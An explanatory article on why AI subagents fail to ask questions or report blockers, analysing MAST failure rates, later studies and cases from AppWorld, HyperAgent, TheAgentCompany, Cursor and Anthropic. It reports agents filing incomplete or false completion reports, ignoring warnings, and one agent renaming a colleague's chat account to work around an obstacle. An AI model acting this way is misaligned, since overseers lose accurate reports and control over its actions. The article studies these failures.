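# Why AI subagents fail to ask questions or report blockers, and the reporting protocols built in response

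## What is an orchestrator–subagent system, and where can a subagent raise a problem?

In an orchestrator–subagent system, one language model (the orchestrator) splits a job into subtasks, assigns them to other model instances (the subagents) and combines the results. Each subagent carries out one subtask. The orchestrator and subagents are all agents, meaning models that repeatedly call a tool such as a web search or a command line, read the result and choose the next call. Some products call the orchestrator the lead, main, root or parent agent. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer such systems, and their manuals illustrate them mostly with programming and research.

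A subagent sometimes hits a problem it cannot solve alone. Its instructions may be open to two readings, or the task may need a password that nobody supplied. The orchestrator or the user may well be able to help, but only if they learn of the problem.

### How delegation works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical cycle. A user submits a question. The lead agent analyses it, chooses a strategy and creates several subagents, which search different aspects of the question in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent then decides whether it has enough information to answer. If not, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy.

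A brief is the instructions and background that the orchestrator gives a subagent with a subtask. Anthropic says a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. In the guide to its Agents API (a service for developers), OpenAI asks for a clear question and an expected result.

Speed is one reason to build systems this way. Independent subtasks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, while a single agent would have to do them one after another. The other main reason is the context window, the text a model can see at one time. Everything an agent reads goes into that window, including long test logs and useless search results. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page on delegation in the coding agent Codex, names two resulting problems. Noisy output buries useful information ("context pollution"), and performance declines as the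 conversation fills with less relevant detail ("context rot"). A subagent can do the noisy work in its own window and return a summary. Designers can also give it specialised instructions or fewer tools, so that a reviewer, for instance, can read files but not change them.

The separate window also cuts the subagent off from most of what the orchestrator knows. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a subagent normally starts with a fresh window. It does not see the conversation with the user or the files the main agent has already read, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. It gets its own standing instructions and the brief, and usually the project's written rules and a snapshot of the code repository's state. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, written for developers who build their own applications, says the brief is the only content the parent passes down, so it must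 include any file path, error message or decision the subagent needs.

One exception is the fork, a subagent in Claude Code that inherits the whole conversation so far. Anthropic recommends forks when any other subagent would need too much background to be useful. A fork's context includes what the user said, but also all the clutter that a fresh context window would have kept out.

The subagent's intermediate steps, such as searches, errors and changes of plan, also stay in its own context window. Only its final message returns to the orchestrator, which may condense it further for the user.

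OpenAI advises keeping short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent, and Anthropic advises the same for tasks that need frequent back-and-forth. Subagents are therefore meant for self-contained work, which should raise few questions. But the orchestrator has to judge whether a subtask is self-contained before anyone has done it, and often before anyone has opened the relevant files.

### An example with two limiters

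Suppose a user mentions that an attacker is guessing passwords from many different network addresses, and later asks for rate limiting on the sign-in page to slow the guessing down. Rate limiting caps the number of requests one caller can make in a given time. The orchestrator gives the coding to a subagent, with a brief that includes the words "use the existing limiter".

The code contains two limiters, one that counts attempts per network address and one that counts attempts per account. An attacker with many addresses can evade the per-address limiter, so this user needs the per-account one. The subagent can open both files and see what each limiter does, but only the user's remark would tell it which to use, and it cannot see that remark.

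| Outcome | What the subagent does | What the orchestrator learns |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Clarification request | Asks which limiter the brief means before it edits anything | That the brief has two readings, while a correction is still cheap |
| Declared assumption | Installs the per-address limiter; reports that it found two and chose this one | The choice and the alternative, once the work is finished |
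| Silent assumption | Installs the per-address limiter; reports that the page now uses the existing limiter | Nothing about a second limiter |
| Blocked report | Tries the per-account limiter, finds that it has no access to the database holding the counts, stops and reports this | The obstacle, and how far the work got |

The code can be exactly the same whether or not the subagent states its assumption, with only a sentence in the report to show the difference. Without that sentence, the report is incomplete but still true, because the page does use an existing limiter. Tests that check whether the limiter works will also pass, so the orchestrator has no particular reason to look further.

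A subagent can sometimes reasonably make an assumption instead of asking. If the guesses had come from a single address, the per-address limiter would have worked, and asking would have caused a needless delay. Whether or not the subagent declares its assumption, it avoids that delay and risks having to redo the work, but declaring it lets the orchestrator compare the choice with what the user said.

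A blocker, unlike an ambiguity, is an obstacle that stops the subagent from finishing the subtask as specified. In the example, the subagent can't get the missing database access by reinterpreting the brief, so someone has to grant the access or change the task.

In a fifth case, the subagent searches the code, finds the per-address limiter and stops looking. It doesn't choose between the two limiters because it never learns that the other one exists. Its report reads the same as it would after a silent assumption, so a reader can only tell the two cases apart by checking the trace, which records the messages and actions of the run.

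### Four failures that look alike

If the sign-in page ends up with the per-address limiter and the attack continues, any of at least four different failures could be the cause.

The subagent may have failed to ask. It saw two limiters, lacked the information to choose between them, and went ahead. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) defines this failure as an inability to request additional information when the data are unclear or incomplete. The definition covers both subagents that have no way to ask and those that can ask but don't.

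The subagent may have failed to report a blocker. In that case, the database refused the connection, and the subagent fell back on the per-address limiter and reported the task complete. It knew that it could not do the job as specified but did not say so, which is different from lacking a fact. MAST, Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, has no separate category for unreported blockers, so anyone labelling a trace with it would have to put one under a related category.

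An agent may have withheld information, which Cemri and colleagues define as failing to share important data that could affect another agent's decisions. The orchestrator withheld information if it knew about the many addresses and left them out of the brief. A second subagent did too if it read the server logs, saw the pattern and did not mention it. An unreported blocker is arguably a special case of withholding, but it is useful to treat it separately because it concerns the state of the subagent's own task, and the orchestrator may close an unfinished job as a result.

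Or an agent may have ignored what another agent told it. The subagent's report named both limiters, but the orchestrator passed the work on without checking which one the user needed. A subagent can also ignore a correction that the orchestrator sends halfway through and carry on as before. In both cases the message arrived, so asking more questions would not have helped.

These failures can also occur together. In one exchange that Cemri and colleagues reproduce, an agent in charge of a phone service did not tell its supervisor what format the username had to take, the supervisor did not ask, and the logins failed repeatedly. Either agent could have prevented the failure. The same researchers warn that a symptom such as missing information can have several root causes, which is a reason to read the trace before choosing a remedy.

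### When a subagent can raise a problem

A return channel is any way a subagent can send something back to the orchestrator. Systems differ in which channels they have and when subagents can use them.

Before starting work, a subagent can read the brief and reply with a question. In Claude Code, the question has to go to the orchestrator because subagents other than forks don't have the tool for asking the user. Even if its final message is the only channel, a subagent can end its run early with a question instead of a result. This is practical if the orchestrator can resume the same subagent with its history intact. Anthropic allows this for most subagents, but two built-in ones, for exploring code and for planning, run once and cannot be resumed.

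Systems differ more in how a subagent can raise a problem during its work. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked. Newer designs allow messages between agents during the work. OpenAI's multi-agent guide for its Responses API, another developer service, lists six actions: create a subagent, send a message, assign further work, wait for an update, interrupt an agent, and list the agents with their current status. Subagents in Claude Code can also have a messaging tool.

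The surrounding software reports some problems during the work, without the subagent deciding to. When a background subagent in Claude Code attempts an action that needs permission, the user sees a prompt that names the subagent. OpenAI's setup page for Codex, also titled *Subagents*, explains that an action that needs a new approval fails if the run has no way to request one, and that the error goes back to the parent. An ambiguous brief produces no error, so the software can't report it this way.

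Nearly every system lets a subagent raise a problem in its final report, but by then the subagent has already done the work based on one reading of the brief. A system can also flag a missing report. In Codex's batch jobs, a separate worker handles each row of a table and must submit a result exactly once. OpenAI's software marks the row as an error if no result arrives, but a worker that guessed and submitted a tidy result still passes this check.

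A subagent may also be able to ask a peer for help. Claude Code can give a subagent that has the messaging tool a list of the other named agents in the session. In the example, the subagent that read the server logs could supply the missing fact about the addresses. It could not give permission, because Anthropic specifies that no message from any agent counts as the user's approval of a pending request. Escalation means passing a question or blocker to an agent or person with the information or the authority to settle it, and a peer may have the information but not the authority.

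### The five steps from problem to remedy

Wherever a subagent raises a problem, the report of it has to survive five steps before it does any good.

1. The subagent notices the problem. It has to search far enough to find the second limiter, and then see that the brief fits both.
2. The subagent decides to raise it. Having found two limiters, it can still pick one and move on.
3. The subagent has a way to send it. A channel must exist, and must be open at a point when an answer would still be useful.
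4. The orchestrator reads it. A message can sit in a queue, and a remark about limiters can get lost among the long reports of several other subagents.
5. The orchestrator acts on it, by answering, changing the task, redoing the work or asking the user.

The fourth step is not fully automatic. Under OpenAI's scheme, sending a message adds it to the recipient's queue but does not start a new turn for that agent. OpenAI also warns developers that a completed "wait" action does not mean the subagent has finished its task. If an orchestrator, or the program around it, treats the end of a wait as the end of the task, it could move on before a subagent's question arrives.

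The failures described above occur at different steps in this sequence. A subagent that does not ask a question or report a blocker may have stopped at any of the first three. Withholding usually means that an agent had a fact but did not send it, because it saw no reason to or had no route. Ignored input is a failure at the last two steps. The later steps are easier to study because the trace shows both the message and the reply. The first two steps are harder to tell apart. If the trace shows that the subagent opened the file with the second limiter, it probably had what it needed to notice the ambiguity, but it may not have connected the file to the brief.

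## How do researchers classify these failures, and how often do they find them?

Researchers count these failures by reading traces and labelling what went wrong. Several papers from 2026 reuse MAST's labels or map their own onto them. MAST's percentages are easy to misread because they are not percentages of runs, and because a missing question is hard to spot in a trace.

### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

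Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers draw categories from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis. Six experts read more than 150 traces, each spending over 20 hours, and noted every kind of failure until new traces revealed no new kinds.

The traces came from five open-source systems. MetaGPT, ChatDev and HyperAgent imitate software teams. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one simulated service, such as email or a music player. AG2, a general framework for building agents, solved maths word problems in this study.

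A list of failure types is only useful if different readers apply it in the same way. Three annotators therefore independently labelled five traces using the first draft of the list. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement in the first round was 0.24. The annotators then split, merged and rewrote the definitions, and agreement rose to 0.92 on five new traces. It was 0.84 on a third set of five, and 0.79 on traces from OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that had not been used to write the definitions.

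The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. Traces average over 15,000 lines, so the researchers used OpenAI's o1 to do most of the labelling, giving it definitions and examples of each mode. The October 2025 version of the paper covers 1,642 traces labelled this way.

Against the experts' labels from the third round, the judge had a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.77 and a kappa of 0.77. The experts had not given about one in six of the labels it gave, and it missed nearly a quarter of the failures they had marked. Without the examples, its precision fell to 0.68 and its recall to 0.62.

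The test covered only five traces, each checked for 14 modes, for a total of 70 yes-or-no decisions. Going by the published scores, the experts answered yes to only about a dozen. The test may have included one or two failures to ask, or none. The judge's overall kappa is therefore decent evidence that it can apply the list as a whole, but very weak evidence of how well it identifies any one mode.

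### The three relevant labels

FM-2.2 (fail to ask for clarification) and FM-2.4 (information withholding) are the formal names for two failures defined earlier. FM-2.5 (ignored other agent's input) means disregarding or not adequately considering other agents' input or recommendations. All three belong to the inter-agent misalignment group.

One run can have several labels. A subagent that picks one of the two limiters without asking gets FM-2.2, and also FM-2.4 if it leaves the second limiter out of its report. If the report names both limiters and the orchestrator passes the work on anyway, the label is FM-2.5.

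The meaning of a code can differ between papers. *ASCon* (2026), a paper on tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it, includes a labelling prompt that defines FM-2.2 as "make request ambiguous", meaning that an agent gives others unclear instructions. Under that definition, the brief that said "use the existing limiter" would be labelled FM-2.2 and the orchestrator would be at fault, whereas MAST's wording places the fault with the subagent. Comparing counts of FM-2.2 across papers therefore requires checking each paper's labelling prompt first.

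### What the percentages measure

In the October 2025 version of the paper, the shares are 6.80% for FM-2.2, 0.85% for FM-2.4 and 1.90% for FM-2.5. In an earlier version, they were 11.65%, 1.66% and 0.17%.

These percentages are shares of failure labels, not of runs. In each version, the 14 percentages add up to about 100%, whereas percentages of runs would add up to more, because one run often has several failures. The 6.80% figure therefore means that roughly 7 of every 100 labels were failures to ask. The share of runs with this failure is 6.80% multiplied by the average number of labels per run, assuming that the judge gives each mode at most once per run. When AG2 ran on GPT-4o, that average was between 2.2 and 3.1, depending on the benchmark, which would put the share of runs between about 15% and 21%. The average for all 1,642 traces may well be different, so this range only illustrates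 how much the share of runs can differ from the share of labels.

Cemri and colleagues also publish raw counts for 400 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT on two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much smaller CodeLlama-7B. The judge gave those runs 1,887 labels, or 4.7 per run, so readers can calculate both kinds of percentage from the same data.

| Failure mode | Earlier version, share of labels | October 2025, share of labels | Open models, share of labels | Open models, share of runs |
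| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| FM-2.2, fail to ask | 11.65% | 6.80% | 1.9% | 9.0% (36 of 400) |
| FM-2.4, withholding | 1.66% | 0.85% | 0.1% | 0.5% (2 of 400) |
| FM-2.5, ignored input | 0.17% | 1.90% | 5.1% | 24.0% (96 of 400) |

Failing to ask (FM-2.2) accounts for 1.9% of the open models' failure labels, but it occurred in one run in eleven. Its share of the labels is low because these runs went wrong in so many other ways. The two models differ a great deal. If each accounts for half of the runs, as the counts suggest, CodeLlama has the FM-2.2 label in 31 of 200 runs and Qwen in 5 of 200. CodeLlama has the label for ignored input in 82 runs and Qwen in 14. But CodeLlama also repeated steps needlessly in 196 of its 200 runs, so a reluctance to ask is unlikely to be the main cause of its failures.

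Between the two versions of the paper, the data grew from just over 200 traces to 1,642, and the mix of systems, tasks and models changed. Failure rates depend heavily on that mix. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had substantially fewer misalignment failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and when both systems used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had far fewer than ChatDev. Adding more runs of one combination can therefore change a percentage even if no agent behaves differently. For this reason, the fall in FM-2.2 (failing to ask) from 11.65% to 6.80% and the elevenfold rise in FM-2.5 (ignoring other agents) are not evidence that agents' behavior changed. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on what agents hand to each other, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because they differ between revisions.

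Cemri and colleagues conclude from a further comparison of successful and failed runs that withholding is one of the more "fatal" modes, since it appears almost only in failed runs. Failing to ask was more common in successful runs than in failed ones, at 10.0% against 5.0% for ChatDev and 8.3% against 5.6% for MetaGPT. The number of runs behind these percentages is unclear, but they are all consistent with 10 successful and 20 failed runs of ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs of MetaGPT. If so, each of these four figures, and each figure for withholding, represents a single run, which is too few to support a conclusion in either direction.

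### Why an unasked question is easy to miss

The judge can see a repeated step in the trace, but must infer a missing question by recognising that the brief was ambiguous, that the agent could not resolve the ambiguity alone, and that somebody else could have.

A judge that misses any of this can still choose another label. If the trace includes the user's remark about many network addresses, the per-address limiter looks like a disobeyed specification (FM-1.1). If the subagent's tests showed only that the limiter worked, the judge can call it incorrect verification (FM-3.3). Neither label is wrong, but neither adds to the count of unasked questions. Cemri and colleagues intend the label to identify the origin of a failure, not the check that failed to catch it. They also find correlations of up to 0.63 between modes with similar symptoms, and warn that an automated judge may confuse them.

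It can also be a mistake to blame every misread instruction on an unasked question. One user prompt asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and the agents wrote a game with a small, fixed list of words. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to rule out a fixed word bank, and ChatDev used a fixed list again. Asking where the words should come from would not have helped, so "disobeyed specification" was the right label. The researchers learned this only from the second experiment, which a judge that reads a single trace can't run.

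Hindsight can also bias the count, by raising it. Once a run has failed, a judge may decide that the brief was unclear and the agent should have asked, even if its assumption was reasonable at the time. The two biases have opposite effects on the count, and MAST's figures cannot show which is larger.

How often agents need to ask questions also depends on the task. For ChatDev and MetaGPT, the researchers chose simple programs with plenty of examples online, such as chess and Sudoku, so the agents had few reasons to ask what was wanted. In AppWorld, the supervisor held the user's login details, and the other agents had instructions to ask for clarification whenever they needed it. MAST's percentages don't show how often agents fail to ask when they should, because they don't separate the occasions that called for a question from the rest.

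### MAST's labels on 2026 models

The models behind MAST's figures date from 2023 to early 2025. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter et al., 2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models. In its system, a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, does the work and can receive advice from a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model judge labelled over 1,600 failed runs, assigning a primary failure mode to each and listing any others present.

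Ignored input was the main failure in 17.3% of failed runs, and the researchers compare this with MAST's 1.9%. MAST's figure is a share of all labels, not of failed runs, and the system also supplies far more advice that an agent could ignore. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, ignored input was the main failure in 58% of failed runs when a trained controller decided when to consult the advisor. The figure was 0% when the orchestrator decided, because it asked for advice only 0.41 times per task on average, which left little to ignore.

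The label seems sound, since people checked 40 of the traces and agreed with the judge's primary label on 35. In the traces where the advisor's last message warned that the work was off track, they found that the working model had received the warning, changed nothing, and declared the task complete.

The same experiment suggests that some failures that look like poor checking were also cases where the system could have sought help but didn't. When the orchestrator controlled consultation, the judge attributed 83% of failures on SWE-bench to verification, or about 88 of 150 runs. With the trained controller, that number fell to 26. Part of the drop came from runs that now succeeded, and part from runs that still failed but were labeled as ignored input. However, the advisor mostly offered better reasoning rather than facts that only the user knew, so these cases are not quite like that of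 the two limiters.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, avoided the judge's guesswork by giving each agent its own private documents, so they knew in advance which agent could answer what. From more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, they derived 20 failure modes. One is the "silent lead", an agent in charge that never contacts a listed peer who holds material the task needs. They treat it as a sharper form of FM-2.2. In a related mode, the lead declares a document unavailable although a peer it never contacted has it. One lead wrote that nobody had provided an expert's report, although a specialist on its team had it, and the finished memo still scored 0.75 out of 1.

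Their list also comes closer than MAST to describing blockers. It includes one failure mode for agents that claim to have done something they did not do, and another for agents that wrongly conclude they lack a capability because one tool refused them and they tried no other. In the second case, the agent honestly reports a blocker that does not exist. In these experiments, however, the agents act for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposed interests, while ordinary subagents all work for the same user. Shekkizhar and colleagues also report only which failures occur, not how often.

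*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports failure to ask at 6.8% and ignored input at 1.9% as rates in its own traces of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Both rates match MAST's October 2025 figures to the decimal, so they are probably copies and should not count as a third measurement. The paper's comparison of the three models does contain new data, in which needless repetition is the most common failure. Incorrect verification separates failed runs from successful ones most clearly. For Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

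This evidence doesn't establish how often agents currently fail to ask questions. The 2026 evidence shows that recent models still fail to ask, and that ignoring input can become the main problem once a system gives agents a lot of advice.

### Errors in the message

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), who built AgentAsk, a module that inserts questions between agents, labelled individual messages instead of whole runs. Their annotators examined each message between agents in 824 execution logs. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the measure for more than two annotators) of 0.84. They sorted the errors into four types.

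| Error type | Share | What is wrong with the message |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Signal Corruption | 36.8% | It contains a wrong fact, a unit mistake or a malformed structure, which later agents treat as correct |
| Data Gap | 29.1% | It leaves out a detail that the receiver needs, such as a condition or a unit |
| Referential Drift | 27.3% | Sender and receiver attach the same name, pronoun or record key to different things |
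| Capability Gap | 6.8% | It gives work to an agent whose role does not suit it |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe how errors divide among these four types, not how many messages or runs contain one. Data Gap and Referential Drift together make up 56.4% of the errors. A question from the receiver could most obviously repair these two types, but this does not mean that the receiver failed to ask in 56.4% of cases. A message that omits a unit can look complete, and then the receiver has no reason to ask.

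The scheme has no type for errors in how an agent handles a sound message, such as an orchestrator ignoring a clear report about two limiters. It does cover unreported blockers. If a subagent could not reach the database but reports the job as done, the failure is classed as Signal Corruption because the subagent has sent a false statement that others will build on.

### Problems that developers report

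*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) uses closed issues rather than traces. Issues are the bug reports and requests that people file on a project's public page. The researchers collected 22,848 of them from 21 open-source projects. A model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent problems, and a manual review reduced these to 944.

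The largest category is Orchestration & Execution (22.0%), which covers problems in directing agents and controlling the order of their work, followed by Memory & State Management (14.7%). Communication has only 2.6%, but many communication failures are counted in the larger categories. Coordination & Handoff, a type within Orchestration & Execution, has 62 issues, more than any other type in that category. In one of them, a developer reports that a subagent could not transfer correctly back to the root agent. Someone reading the traces could easily mistake this broken return channel for an agent's decision not to report.

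The selection probably missed many relevant issues. Two people judged that 102 of 500 randomly sampled issues, or about 20%, concerned multi-agent problems, but the final selection kept only 4% of the full collection. Much stricter criteria could also explain that gap. Based on the sample's figures, the model missed 20 of the 102, typically those where the connection was clear only from context. Nobody reviewed the issues that the model rejected from the full collection.

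A more basic limit is that the study includes only problems that somebody noticed and blamed on the software. Developers file an issue when a subagent never starts or a process never ends, but they may see nothing to report when a subagent guesses and returns a tidy result. The study is useful for finding broken channels and lost context, but readers can learn almost nothing from its categories about how often agents choose not to ask.

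### Three names for the two-limiters error

The three approaches label the silent choice of the per-address limiter differently and place the fault in different parts of the system.

| Classification | Label | Where the fault lies |
| :- | :- | :- |
| MAST, by Cemri and colleagues | FM-2.2, fail to ask for clarification | The subagent's decision |
| Message errors, by Lin and colleagues | Data Gap or Referential Drift | The brief |
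| Reported issues, by Rehman and colleagues | Context Loss, if anyone reports it | The passing of context between agents |

Whether this error is a Data Gap or Referential Drift depends on what the orchestrator knew. If it meant the per-account limiter when it wrote "the existing limiter", the error is Referential Drift, because the two agents took the same words to refer to different things. If it did not know there were two limiters, the phrase had no definite meaning for it. The error is then a Data Gap, because the brief left out the remark about many addresses, which would have let the subagent choose between them.

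Rehman and colleagues list Context Loss under Orchestration & Execution and use it for user instructions and task constraints that do not reach the agent that needs them. In their example, a team of agents kept using the wrong web domain even though the user had specified another. A developer might object that nothing was lost in the case of the limiters, because Claude Code subagents normally start without the conversation by design. The maintainers could then close the report as expected behaviour.

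If the subagent stopped searching after the first limiter, MAST's label becomes doubtful, because the subagent never faced a choice to ask about. The label for the brief stays the same, since the brief lacked the remark about the addresses either way.

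## What do recorded cases in research and coding systems look like?

Some published cases include extracts from the trace, so readers can see which agent sent which message. Most of the others are developers' recollections of systems they built. The developers usually explain what went wrong and what fixed it, but readers can rarely tell from these accounts whether a subagent noticed a problem and didn't report it or never noticed it.

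The published cases are a selected sample, because somebody had to notice each failure and think it worth describing. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that 75.17% of failures raised no error and produced a plausible answer that people recognised as unusable only when they inspected the output. Silent assumptions tend to fail this way, so they are probably underrepresented in the published cases. Cemri and colleagues also picked their extracts to illustrate particular labels, and companies mostly write about projects that eventually succeeded. The cases therefore can't show how common each kind of failure is, but they can show how a failure unfolds and which of the five steps broke: noticing the problem, deciding to raise it, having a channel, the orchestrator reading the message, or the orchestrator acting on it.

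### Failed logins in AppWorld

The phone-service failure mentioned earlier comes from AppWorld. The phone agent had the documentation for its app, including the username format, and the supervisor had the user's name, email address, contact details and passwords. Together, the two agents probably had everything needed to log in.

Neither agent brought up the format, and the repeated failed logins caused the whole task to fail. Asking about the format would have helped before the first attempt, or at the latest after the first refusal.

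The phone agent failed at the first or second step, depending on whether it connected the refusals with the format in its documentation. The printed extract shows only messages, so we can't tell which. The third step didn't cause the failure, because the two agents could exchange messages without limit and the phone agent had instructions to ask. The supervisor could also have asked why the logins kept failing, but didn't.

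In another AppWorld trace, the subagent did ask for help. The user wanted to give five stars to every song in their Spotify playlists, and the Spotify agent asked the supervisor for an access token, a temporary key a service normally issues after login. The supervisor looked for the token among the user's stored passwords, and a password ended up being used as the token. The first four steps worked, but the fifth failed because the supervisor guessed what the subagent needed instead of asking how to obtain a token. Cemri and colleagues label this trace as a failure to ask for clarification, so the label can also apply to a supervisor that answers a subagent's question badly.

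### Reports that the receiver misread or ignored

An agent can also report a blocker correctly and get no help. In a trace from AG2, the system that solved maths word problems, a question about ribbon for gift bows left out both the amount of ribbon and the size of the bows. The solving agent replied that nobody could answer it without more information, and gave an example of a missing fact. The agent managing the conversation replied with a stock instruction to keep solving the problem. The solver said twice more that it lacked information, and got the same instruction each time.

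Cemri and colleagues judge that the solver was right. The failure was at the fourth or fifth step, since the reply was the same whatever the solver wrote. It wasted only a few turns, but in a system with a real user, the same loop would have stopped a legitimate question from reaching the only person who could answer it. The researchers classify the trace as a failure to recognise when to stop, so it isn't included in MAST's counts for failing to ask, withholding information or ignoring input.

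In HyperAgent, a Planner directs a Navigator that finds code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs it. According to the researchers' summary, while the agents were working on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the Executor stated that its output was "just an example", but the Planner thanked it for running the test and took the test as passed. The Executor had disclosed the essential fact, so this is a failure at the fourth step. It could have made the fact harder to miss by first saying plainly that it had run no test.

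In the printed extract from the same run, however, the Navigator worked out a possible fix in its own notes but sent the Planner only the code snippets. Nobody had asked it for solutions, which may be why it didn't report the fix. Here the second step failed, and the Navigator might have shared the idea if the Planner had asked an open question, such as whether it had seen anything else useful.

HyperAgent's Editor made a false report in a third run, on a bug in the web framework Flask. It wrote out a patch and said the change was in the file. The error came to light when the Executor's test failed because the method did not recognise the new parameter, and the Executor concluded that nobody had applied the edit. The Editor seems to have mistaken writing the patch for applying it, which is a failure at the first step. The extract shows no obstacle that it met and concealed, and an agent that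 believes it has made the edit has no reason to ask anything.

### The semiconductor shortage

In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent could give subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This is Anthropic's best-known case, but the company recounts it from memory, without a trace or the user's original question.

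The subagent that chose 2021 had a brief that fit either period. Asking which one the lead meant would have taken little effort before the first search, and the lead could probably have answered from the user's query. But asking was awkward, because the subagent would have had to return the question as its final message, and the lead would not have read it until the slowest of the other subagents finished. Anthropic does not say whether the subagent noticed the second reading, so the failure could lie at any of the first three steps. The design of the third step would have discouraged a question even if the subagent had noticed.

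The duplicated work had a different cause. Each of the two subagents had a sensible topic and no reason to ask questions. Neither could see the other's assignment, and they had no way to coordinate, so the lead had to prevent the overlap by dividing the topic properly.

Anthropic doesn't say what the incident cost, but it reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Developers pay for tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so a redundant subagent is a real expense. In the same account, Anthropic mentions early agents that searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist, when it would have been more useful to report that they couldn't find them.

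When users complained that agents missed obvious information, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or broken tools until they recorded full traces.

### The renamed colleague

An older case, from the benchmark *TheAgentCompany* (2024), involves a bolder workaround. The benchmark gives an agent office tasks in a simulated software company, where language models play its colleagues and everyone talks through the chat program RocketChat. The agent is not strictly a subagent, but it is in a similar position because its colleagues have information it needs.

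In one task, the agent had to question a particular person but could not find them in RocketChat, so it renamed another user to that person's name. The agent had clearly noticed the obstacle, since it tried to get around it, but it did not raise it. It could have asked any colleague how to reach the right person, or stopped and reported that it couldn't. Renaming the other user did not give them the missing person's knowledge. The researchers describe the case in three sentences, without the trace, the model's name or the score, so the workaround's effect on the result is unknown.

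In another task, the agent asked a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent never contacted her and considered the task finished. Most remedies for missing questions would not address this failure, because the agent asked the question and received an answer, then ignored it.

The benchmark also included an orchestrator–subagent system, OWL RolePlay. Its main agent delegated web browsing to a subagent, which often ran out of steps before it finished. The main agent learned of this blocker and delegated the job again with a revised plan, but the subagent often failed to resume where it had left off and lost much of its earlier progress. With GPT-4o as the model, OWL completed 4.0% of the tasks, while OpenHands, a single-agent system, completed 8.6%. The researchers attributed the gap to differences in design,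 including OWL's difficulty in preserving progress and context. Even the best model in the benchmark completed only 30% of the tasks, so these systems were weak by current standards.

### Cursor's browser project

By 2026, developers were running hundreds of coding agents for days at a time, often with nobody available to answer a question. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had its agents write a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin, who led the work, told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that Cursor wanted to see how a large group of agents would behave and never meant to compete with Chrome.

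*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, 2026) describes a first design in which all agents had equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which used locks to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. There was a gap at the third step because, without an orchestrator, an agent that met a hard problem had nobody to pass it to.

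Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Wilson Lin, 2026) describes the final version, in which a worker has no information about the larger system, exchanges no messages while it works, and sends one handoff at the end. The group produced about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour at its peak, and humans did not intervene after it started.

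The problems came from vague human instructions. The humans told the agents to implement the specifications for web browsers, and the agents went deep into obscure features that hardly any website uses. The humans also said to write the browser from scratch, but some agents imported existing libraries for parts they could have written themselves. The agents couldn't learn from the specifications which features Cursor cared about. Questions needed to come before the launch, while somebody was still there to answer them.

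The design gave workers no third step until the handoff. Lin blames the instructions and writes that the system followed them exactly, which may be too generous to the agents. Workers could include concerns and deviations in their handoffs, so one that was unsure whether "from scratch" allowed a library could at least have declared its choice there. Lin doesn't report whether any did. Cursor corrected the problem in a later run by listing the libraries that agents must not use. Lin also blames the initial specification for a more serious failure, an early version of the browser whose architecture could not be extended into a full browser.

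Cursor's choice of models may have made questions even rarer. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and hand back control, while GPT-5.2 was much better at long autonomous work. Stopping has no benefit when nobody replies. But Lin does not distinguish between stopping to cut corners and stopping to get an answer, and a developer who selects models for persistence could eliminate both.

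### Sixteen agents and one kernel

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a system that deliberately gave agents no opportunity to stop and ask questions. Carlini notes that Claude Code normally works for a while, then stops to ask a question, give a status update or request clarification. His program ran it in an endless loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Sixteen agents worked on the same code without an orchestrator. They could claim tasks by writing text files and often kept notes on failed approaches, but they had no way to message each other.

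This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which amounts to one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

The third step was missing here too, but a message would have only partly helped. If one agent had announced that it was fixing the bug, the other fifteen would have stopped overwriting its work, but they would still have had nothing to do. Carlini solved the problem with a new test program that divided the work. It compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler, so different agents ran into different bugs.

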